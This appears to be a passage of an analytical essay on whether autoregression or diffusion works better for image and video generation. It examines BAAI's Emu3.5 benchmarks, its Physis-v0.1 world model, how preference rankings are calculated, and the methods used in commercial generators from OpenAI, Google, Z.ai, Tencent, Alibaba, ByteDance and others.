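BAAI relies much more on diffusion for video. The transformer generates tokens for a few keyframes, and a separate diffusion model generates the frames between them. BAAI built this video decoder from Wan2.2, an existing video generator with 5 billion parameters. The decoder receives the keyframe tokens, a mask that shows which frames they belong to and, optionally, a description of what happens in between. BAAI trained it first on one-second clips and then on clips of two to five seconds.

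The autoregressive model thus sets where a scene begins and ends, and diffusion generates the motion between keyframes. Emu3 generated that motion itself, four frames at a time. BAAI published no VBench score for Emu3.5, so its video can't be compared directly with Emu3's.

### Scores against Gemini 2.5 Flash Image

BAAI compared Emu3.5 mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's image generator at the time. Higher scores in the table are better. ImgEdit and GEdit-Bench test editing, OmniContext tests whether a model can put given people or objects into new scenes, and ICE-Bench covers 31 tasks. LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K test how well a model renders text in images.

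| Test | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Another strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit | 4.41 | 4.28 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509: 4.35 |
| GEdit-Bench | 7.59 | 7.10 | Qwen-Image-Edit: 7.56 |
| OmniContext | 8.82 | 7.84 | GPT-4o: 8.80 |
| ICE-Bench | 0.637 | 0.631 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509: 0.616 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.976 | 0.869 | GPT-Image-1: 0.956 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.928 | 0.326 | Qwen-Image: 0.946 |
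| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.912 | 0.736 | GPT-Image-1: 0.857 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the outputs on ImgEdit and OmniContext, and GPT-4o scored those on GEdit-Bench. ICE-Bench uses a set of open models and simpler measurements. Emu3.5's leads in editing are mostly small, and Gemini did better on several ICE-Bench tasks, including face swaps and copying the style of a reference picture.

On the text part of OneIG-EN, which tests lettering in images, Emu3.5 scored 0.994, compared with 0.894 for Gemini. It also beat UniAR, the other model with discrete image tokens that does well on this test. BAAI had rewarded this skill in reinforcement learning, and the diffusion decoder may also have helped. But Emu3.5 scored only 0.151 for image diversity, tied with GPT-Image-1 for the lowest of the 15 models compared. Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity because it teaches a model to repeat whatever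 earns high scores.

For tasks that mix text and pictures, BAAI had ChatGPT choose between answers from Emu3.5 and Gemini. ChatGPT preferred Emu3.5's illustrated stories in 49.2% of comparisons and Gemini's in 40.5%, and called the rest ties. For illustrated instructions, the shares were 51.5% and 39.0%. Emu3.5's lead was much larger in exploring imaginary places (65.5% to 34.5%) and showing the stages of a robot's task (67.1% to 30.5%). BAAI had fine-tuned Emu3.5 on 200,000 examples of exploration and 973,000 of robot tasks, and drew some of each test set from the same kinds of material. The larger leads may therefore reflect specialised training more than the method of generation.

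BAAI published no human ratings for any of these comparisons, and lists the limited evaluation of the mixed tasks among Emu3.5's weaknesses. It also published no scores on tests of answering questions about images, such as MMMU and MMBench, which it had reported for Emu3. Emu3.5 therefore strengthens the case that an autoregressive model can generate and edit images well, but adds little evidence that the same model can match specialised models at understanding them.

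### What the loss curves cover

BAAI argues that Emu3.5 gets steadily better at unfamiliar tasks with more training. Its evidence is that the model's loss fell on all nine held-out datasets during the first stage of pre-training. Three of these contain the same kinds of data as the training set, three come from public benchmarks of mixed text and images, and three come from the data for later fine-tuning.

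This suggests that the model had not reached the limit of what it could learn from more data. But all the curves come from a single model, so they don't show how much a larger one would gain, which the scaling laws of Tong and colleagues are meant to predict. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better pictures, as Ho and colleagues found with diffusion.

BAAI puts the tokenizer first in its list of future work because 1,024 tokens for a 512 by 512 image are still too many. It also wants generation to be faster than it is with DiDA. Both problems come from turning an image into a long sequence of discrete tokens.

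### From the next token to the next physical state

In June 2026, BAAI presented Physis-v0.1, which it calls the first general world foundation model (CGTN, 2026). A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A robot could use one to predict that a cup will fall if it pushes the cup off a table.

Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, described the project as the next step after Emu. In 董's (2026) interview, *对话智源王仲远：视频生成不等于世界模型*, he said BAAI had essentially worked out the multimodal route by early 2026 and was leaving the rest to industry. He added that Emu had originally combined only text, images and video, without sound or movement. BAAI was still presenting Emu3.5 as its native multimodal model at the June conference, according to 钛媒体's *智源王仲远：世界模型是通往物理AGI之桥*.

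Physis-v0.1 takes in more kinds of data than Emu3.5. An encoder turns video, depth images, three-dimensional point clouds and readings of force and touch into a common representation of a physical state, according to 证券时报's launch report, *从“预测下一个词”到“预测下一个物理状态” 智源研究院发布全球首个通用世界基座模型*. The model predicts the next state instead of the next pixel or frame, and can reason about more than 50 kinds of physical situation. Wang told 邱 (2026), in *专访智源研究院院长王仲远：VLA不会死，但世界模型是未来*, that separate decoders then turn the result into language, actions or pictures.

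BAAI's descriptions don't settle whether Physis-v0.1 uses autoregression or diffusion, so the model isn't yet evidence for either side. Predicting one state after another is autoregressive in time, but a model can generate each state by diffusion, as Tao and colleagues' MF-1 does with chunks of text and images. 钛媒体 refers to the states as tokens, but tokens can be continuous or discrete. Wang also said there that the project continues Emu3.5's approach of compressing all kinds of data into one space and training on them together. That describes what the model learns from, and either method could use the same approach.

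*Emu3.5* already described its model as predicting "the next state", which it did token by token, so the phrase "next physical state" doesn't necessarily mean a new method, either. BAAI has more clearly changed what it wants a model to predict. Wang now argues that video generators such as OpenAI's Sora learn what the world looks like without learning its physics, and can easily produce a herd of flying pigs. The same objection seems to apply to Emu3, because it predicts tokens from a tokenizer that BAAI trained to reproduce pixels.

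It is also unclear who developed Physis-v0.1. 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026) attributes it to Inverse Matrix, a start-up that presented it at BAAI's conference. Chen Boyuan, one of the company's founders, also heads a world-model centre at BAAI, according to 董, so Physis-v0.1 may be a joint project.

BAAI's early demonstrations included realistic refraction of light and a clock that showed the right time after the camera turned away and back. Wang called the model "very early" and acknowledged the project might fail. The launch reports by CGTN and 证券时报 give no benchmark scores.

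At the same conference, BAAI released Brainμ 1.0, which turns brain signals from humans, macaques and mice into tokens and links them to language, images and video, 证券时报 reported. Lu and colleagues' masked diffusion model also handles brain signals, so this extension isn't evidence that either autoregression or diffusion is better.

### Two readings of Emu3.5

Emu3.5 can be read as a success for autoregressive training. BAAI used next-token prediction to pre-train the model on almost 14 trillion tokens and to fine-tune it, and sampled token by token during reinforcement learning. Converting the model with DiDA took only a few billion more tokens, less than 0.1% of the pre-training total. The unconverted model is slow, but its scores are as good or slightly better. On this reading, diffusion is just a faster way to run a model that autoregression has already trained, much as distillation speeds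 up a diffusion model. Google DeepMind followed the same pattern for text when it converted Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma.

The other reading is that BAAI brought diffusion back because it needed it. Wang had said in 2024 that next-token prediction entirely removed the need for diffusion. A year later, BAAI was using diffusion to cut image generation time from two minutes to ten seconds, double the resolution and generate the motion in videos. With DiDA, Emu3.5 is a hybrid model by the usual definition. The small amount of training needed for the conversion also excludes the training behind the two diffusion decoders, which BAAI started from models that other developers had trained.

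For still images, the first reading holds up fairly well, since the token-by-token model produces good pictures, though slowly. That doesn't show that autoregression is the best way to train such a model, because BAAI did not train a hybrid of the same size on the same data. For video, the second reading is more convincing. BAAI had already shown with Emu3 that an autoregressive model could generate continuous motion, but it gave that task to a diffusion model in Emu3.5. With the new tokenizer, which does not compress time, five seconds of video at 24 frames per second and 512 by 512 pixels would again take 122,880 tokens. At Emu3.5's speed with FlagScale, the clip would take about an hour to generate.

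## What developers use in released systems

BAAI prefers autoregression but turned to diffusion in Emu3.5 for speed and for video. Companies that sell image and video generators have less interest in using a single method for everything, and they lose customers if their models are slow, expensive or poor. Their disclosed choices are therefore a useful test of both methods. Several companies have described one version in detail but not later ones, so readers often have to infer a later version's method from an older one.

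### How preference rankings work

Public rankings of generators rely mostly on blind votes. A voter sees two results for the same prompt without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. The site then turns the votes into a score R for each model. On the usual Elo scale, borrowed from chess, the scores predict how often model A will beat model B:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

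Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that Arena, the best-known of these sites, calculates its coding scores with a Bradley–Terry model. This chooses all the scores together, so that the recorded votes become as probable as possible:

L = −∑ log p(winner beats loser)

The order of the votes does not affect the scores, unlike in chess, where ratings change after every game. Arena probably scores images and video the same way.

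A model with a clear lead can still lose many comparisons. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with 1339 points, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 ranked second with 1265. By the formula, people would prefer the older model in about 40% of comparisons. According to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026), GPT Image 2 led on Arena by more than 240 points in April. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of the time.

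Further down the rankings, differences are often too small to matter. Arena's video ranking of 12 May 2026 drew on 420,893 votes for 39 models. The leading model, from ByteDance, had 1457 points, give or take nine. Arena (2026) listed a Google model third with 1372 points, but given the margin of error, its true place could be anywhere from third to eighth.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, *AI大模型周榜*. In the 30 November 2026 edition, it cautions that the scores measure taste rather than ability, and that readers should not compare scores from different rankings. Positions also change quickly. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's video model Wan 3.0 entered the top three in early September and was eighth by mid-November.

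The rankings also compare whole products. One of the top five image entries on Artificial Analysis is labeled "agentic", which suggests that other software plans or checks the picture, and the top two are listed at a "high" setting. A good score may therefore depend a lot on factors other than how the model generates an image.

A single score also hides differences between tasks. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that when the image company Everypixel had 13 production professionals compare leading models, they preferred different models for different jobs. GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage when the professionals compared the two directly. The overall score also depends on how each did against everything else in the comparison.

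### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025 and described it as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT, unlike the diffusion-based DALL·E models before it. This is the most prominent commercial use of the method BAAI favours. OpenAI did not say whether the tokens are discrete or how they become pixels. However, one of its launch examples was a generated photograph of a whiteboard with a small diagram showing tokens passing through a transformer and then a diffusion stage to produce pixels. The diagram suggests that GPT-4o's generator is an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder, but it does not establish the design.

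GPT Image 2 is two generations newer. Duke University's article describes it as using a GPT-5 reasoning model to plan the layout and check the spelling before drawing. The article cites no OpenAI source for this, and the description would fit either autoregression or diffusion, since a language model can write a plan for a diffusion model to follow. It is reasonable to guess that GPT Image 2 still generates images by autoregression.

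Google has disclosed even less about its Gemini image models, which it markets as Nano Banana. Its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models said that they could output images directly as discrete image tokens, and cited the original DALL·E and Parti, both autoregressive. Google released the first Nano Banana in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro, built on Gemini 3 Pro, that November. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* lists the Pro image model's architecture details and training methods as undisclosed. Google may have kept the 2023 design, added a diffusion decoder to it, or replaced it.

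Elon Musk's company xAI was clearer about Aurora, the image generator it released in December 2024. It described Aurora as an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network trained to predict the next token in mixed text and images. This method is close to Emu3's, and xAI put it into a consumer product within three months of the Emu3 preprint.

### GLM-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0

Two Chinese companies have released large open models that combine autoregression and diffusion, and have explained how.

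GLM-Image, which Z.ai released in January 2026, combines an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder. The autoregressive model, which has 9 billion parameters and is based on the company's GLM-4 language model, first produces about 256 discrete tokens that sketch the whole picture. It then produces about 1,000 to 4,000 more for an image of 1,024 to 2,048 pixels a side. The decoder, which has 7 billion parameters, turns these tokens into pixels. Emu3 would need 16,384 tokens for a 1,024-pixel square image, about 16 times as many, because its tokens have to encode the fine detail that GLM-Image leaves to the decoder.

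Z.ai also trained the two parts with separate rewards. It rewarded the autoregressive part for attractive pictures that match the prompt, and the diffusion decoder for fine detail and accurate lettering. The decoder has an extra network that encodes the shapes of the characters it draws. Legible text therefore depends partly on the decoder, although the autoregressive part determines what the picture contains.

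Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, released in September 2025, follows the Transfusion design, using next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. Tencent built it from an existing language model, and it has 80 billion parameters, about 13 billion of which are active for each token. The model can write out its reasoning about a prompt before generating the image, so it can plan the image autoregressively and then produce all of it with diffusion.

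Neither model is purely autoregressive. Z.ai's model uses autoregression for more of the process, to generate the image tokens as well as the words. Tencent's model does not round the image. Both companies had a strong language model to start from, and neither has published a comparison with an equally large model of the other design.

### Qwen-Image, FLUX and Seedream

Other leading image generators use diffusion for the entire picture and a language model only to read the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, is a 20-billion-parameter diffusion transformer trained with flow matching. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, converts the prompt into vectors that guide the diffusion transformer. For editing, Qwen2.5-VL also encodes the original picture's meaning, and an image compressor encodes its exact appearance. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues,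 2026) classifies Qwen-Image as a modular assembly around a frozen language model and argues that such designs limit how deeply text and images can interact.

FLUX.2, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, has a similar structure. It pairs a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral with a flow-matching transformer, and the combined system both generates and edits images. ByteDance described Seedream 4.0 in 2025 as a diffusion transformer working on compressed images. Its successor, Seedream 5.0 Pro, was sixth on Arena's image ranking at the beginning of August 2026, according to IT之家. Seedream 5.5 entered the ranking in eleventh place in late November. Judging from Seedream 4.0, both later versions probably still use diffusion.

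HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, from the Chinese company HiDream.ai, reached second place on Artificial Analysis in June 2026 with a different structure. 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) describes it as a single transformer that puts pixels and text into one shared space, without a separate text encoder or image compressor. This sounds like BAAI's vision, but readers can't infer from a shared space how the model generates. For example, Tao and colleagues' MF-1 also uses one transformer for text and images, and it generates both by flow matching.

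An and colleagues' survey of recent models gives a rough idea of how common discrete tokens are. It lists 8 of the 14 unified models that generate images as using a discrete scheme, including Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro, but none of the models it categorizes as designed for a particular kind of output, such as Seedream 3.0, Kling-Omni and Wan2.2. A discrete scheme isn't always autoregressive, though. Of the eight, LLaDA2.0-Uni comes from a family of masked diffusion models, and SenseNova-U1 has a successor, SenseNova-U1.5, that generates images by flow matching.

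### Video generators

Every leading video developer that has explained its method in some detail has described diffusion. OpenAI set the pattern in 2024 when it described Sora as a transformer that removes noise from patches of compressed video. OpenAI said that Sora 2, released in September 2025, built on the original. 连线Insight's *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (2026) reports that Sora closed in the first half of 2026 because of commercial difficulties.

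Google's Veo 3, from May 2025, applies diffusion to compressed video and compressed sound together, so that speech and footsteps can match the picture. ByteDance described Seedance 1.0 in 2025 as a diffusion transformer with separate layers for space and time. Kuaishou has described both its original Kling model and Kling-Omni, from December 2025, as diffusion transformers. The current versions of Seedance and Kling are one or more generations newer. 光锥智能's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026) reports that Kling 4.0 generates 30 seconds of 4K video at a time.

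Google's Gemini Omni could be the exception. A later version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, took first place on two Arena rankings on 5 November 2026, according to 魏's *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) calls the original a "transformer-based model" with native support for text, images, video and audio, but does not say how it generates output, and transformers can use either autoregression or diffusion.

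Two other details give mixed evidence about how Gemini Omni Flash generates video. Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, describes a single model that returns both video and text, with a limit of 57,920 output tokens. A token limit would be natural for an autoregressive model, but at Emu3's rate this one would cover only 2.4 seconds of video, so Google must either compress video far more or count tokens just to measure usage. The model card describes Gemini Omni Flash as combining Gemini's intelligence with Google's "generative media models". Those include Veo, so Gemini Omni may well be a hybrid. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page still listed Veo separately, as a specialised model.

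量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports that MAGI-2, a 480-billion-parameter model from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, took first place on Artificial Analysis for turning images into video. The company's earlier MAGI-1 generated video in chunks of 24 frames, using diffusion within each chunk and the preceding chunks as context, so it was autoregressive from chunk to chunk, like MF-1. If MAGI-2 works the same way, leading video systems do use autoregression, though each step generates about a second of video instead of one token.

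The table lists each model's method and latest reported placing. "Inferred" means the developer described the method for an earlier version. A dash means the ranking reports named above give no placing for that model.

| Model | Date | Method | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | By April 2026 | Autoregression, inferred from GPT-4o; decoder undisclosed | 1st, Artificial Analysis, June 2026 |
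| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | Early 2026 | Unknown; undisclosed for Nano Banana Pro | 4th, Artificial Analysis, June 2026 |
| GLM-Image (Z.ai) | January 2026 | Autoregression for image tokens, then a diffusion decoder | – |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | September 2025 | Autoregression for text, diffusion for images | – |
| Qwen Image 2 (Alibaba) | 2026 | Diffusion, inferred from Qwen-Image | – |
| FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs) | November 2025 | Flow matching | – |
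| Seedream 5.5 (ByteDance) | November 2026 | Diffusion, inferred from Seedream 4.0 | 11th, Arena, November 2026 |
| **Video** | | | |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | November 2026 | Unknown; model card for the first version names no method | 1st on two Arena rankings, November 2026 |
| Veo 3 (Google) | May 2025 | Diffusion | Google's best video model was 3rd, Arena, May 2026 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | September 2025; since closed | Diffusion, inferred from Sora | OpenAI's best video model was 4th, Arena, May 2026 |
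| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | July 2026 | Diffusion, inferred from Seedance 1.0 | 7th, Arena, November 2026 |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | October 2026 | Diffusion, inferred from Kling-Omni | – |
| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | By September 2026 | Diffusion, inferred from Wan2.2 | 8th, Arena, November 2026 |
| MAGI-2 (Sand.ai) | November 2026 | Diffusion in successive chunks, inferred from MAGI-1 | 1st for image-to-video, Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |

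### Does the method fit the task?

A common view is that autoregression is better where a picture depends on language, as in lettering, editing and long instructions, while diffusion is better at photographic detail and video. Some evidence supports this. GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI calls autoregressive, became known for following detailed instructions and writing legible text. Z.ai says GLM-Image roughly matches ordinary diffusion models in general image quality but is clearly better at lettering and at pictures that require knowledge.

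Google's success is harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) describes how Nano Banana Pro went viral for its clean lettering, sensible diagrams and ability to change part of a picture without starting again. The common view would predict these strengths in an autoregressive model, but it would be circular to conclude from them that Nano Banana Pro is autoregressive and then count it as support for that view.

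Models whose methods are known do not fit this pattern. Qwen-Image uses diffusion, yet it beat Emu3.5 at rendering long Chinese texts in BAAI's own comparison, 0.946 to 0.928. Everypixel's professionals favoured Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing. They also rated GPT Image 2 highly for photorealism, supposedly a strength of diffusion, though a diffusion decoder could explain that.

The language model that processes the prompt may explain the pattern better. Nearly all the leading image generators with published designs contain one with billions of parameters, which either generates image tokens, as in GLM-Image, or only guides a diffusion model, as in FLUX.2. In either design, a better language model should improve spelling, layout and the handling of long instructions. Emu3 fits this explanation, since its weak results on short prompts improved a lot when GPT-4V rewrote the prompts.

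Training also affects performance. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 scored 79 points higher on Arena than the previous version, and 91 points higher in text rendering, according to *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Because one update can improve text rendering that much, a lead in text rendering is weak evidence of how a model generates images.

Video fits the common view better, since all the disclosed methods use diffusion. The weaknesses of these models fit it too. According to 魏, complaints from people who work with them include faces that change between shots, products that don't match the reference picture and garbled Chinese characters on shop signs. But no leading video generator is known to work token by token, so it is unclear whether an autoregressive model would avoid these faults.

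A demonstration of MAGI-2 is also relevant to Huang's view that diffusion captures little of the relationships between objects. Sand.ai gave the model a picture of a 9 by 9 sudoku, and it generated a video in which the correct numbers appear in the grid. According to 量子位, the company said that it had turned off prompt enhancement and that no language model had supplied the answer. Solving a sudoku requires capturing such relationships, because every number depends on the rest of its row, column and box. Sand.ai chose the demonstration itself, and one solved puzzle does not give a success rate. Still, if MAGI-2 uses diffusion as MAGI-1 did, it is a counterexample to the strongest version of Huang's argument.

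### What adoption can show

A product with many users has to work reliably, at a price people will pay. For video, that is strong evidence against generating one small token at a time with the methods BAAI has published. Sand.ai charges 15 yuan for 30 seconds of 1080p video. Emu3 would need

30 × 24,576 = 737,280 tokens

for a clip of that length at only 512 by 512 pixels, which would take more than an hour and a half at the speed BAAI reported. Competition is pushing prices down further. Vidu Q4 Preview, from another Chinese company, launched in October 2026 at as little as 0.09 yuan per second, and Google cut the price of Gemini Omni by 30% in November.

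For still images, GPT-4o showed that autoregression works in a product on a very large scale, but not that it works without diffusion, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's decoder. The open models from Z.ai and Tencent are evidence for combining the two methods, as is the ranking of SenseNova U1 Pro, which belongs to a family of hybrids. EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reports that it came sixth for both generation and editing in November, behind models from OpenAI's GPT Image 2.x series.

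However, companies choose a method for many reasons besides its quality. Z.ai and Tencent could start from language models they already had. A video company with a working diffusion model would have to replace trained staff, tuned software and years of experiments if it switched methods. ByteDance and Kuaishou also run large video platforms, which probably gives them better access to training data than most research groups, whatever method they use. Investors also strengthen the established method's advantage. Kling raised 19.8 billion yuan in November 2026 at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to 魏.

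Commercial failure can be equally misleading. Sora closed even though diffusion was working well for its competitors, and one of OpenAI's video models ranked fourth on Arena in May 2026. The closure is some evidence that video services are expensive to run and hard to make money from, but weak evidence about diffusion.

The dominant method can also change within a few years, so current adoption may not predict which method will prevail. Hu and colleagues counted papers on video generation at the leading computer-vision conferences. Generative adversarial networks, an older method that trains one network to produce output a second network can't distinguish from real data, rose from 20 papers in 2018 to a peak of 69 in 2022. Diffusion overtook them the next year, by 44 papers to 25, and their count had fallen to 21 by 2025.

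Huang answers the argument from adoption in the interview that Geopolitechs published in English. He says that once a path is "proven to work, companies will naturally follow" and invest much larger sums in it. On this view, diffusion dominates products because of what researchers had established a few years earlier, and the effect of Emu3 should appear later.

The history of image generation only partly supports his view. Companies had built autoregressive image models before BAAI did, including DALL·E in 2021, Parti in 2022 and Chameleon in May 2024. OpenAI showed images generated by GPT-4o that same month, four months before the Emu3 preprint. These companies invested in the approach while it was still unproven, so caution alone can't explain why others chose diffusion.

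His reply is more plausible for video, where Emu3 was unusual and a failed training run is very expensive. But it makes the strong form of BAAI's claim hard to test, because a lack of adoption could just mean that companies haven't followed yet. Two years after the Emu3 preprint, no leading video developer is known to have switched to generating video token by token, and BAAI has moved in the other direction with Emu3.5.
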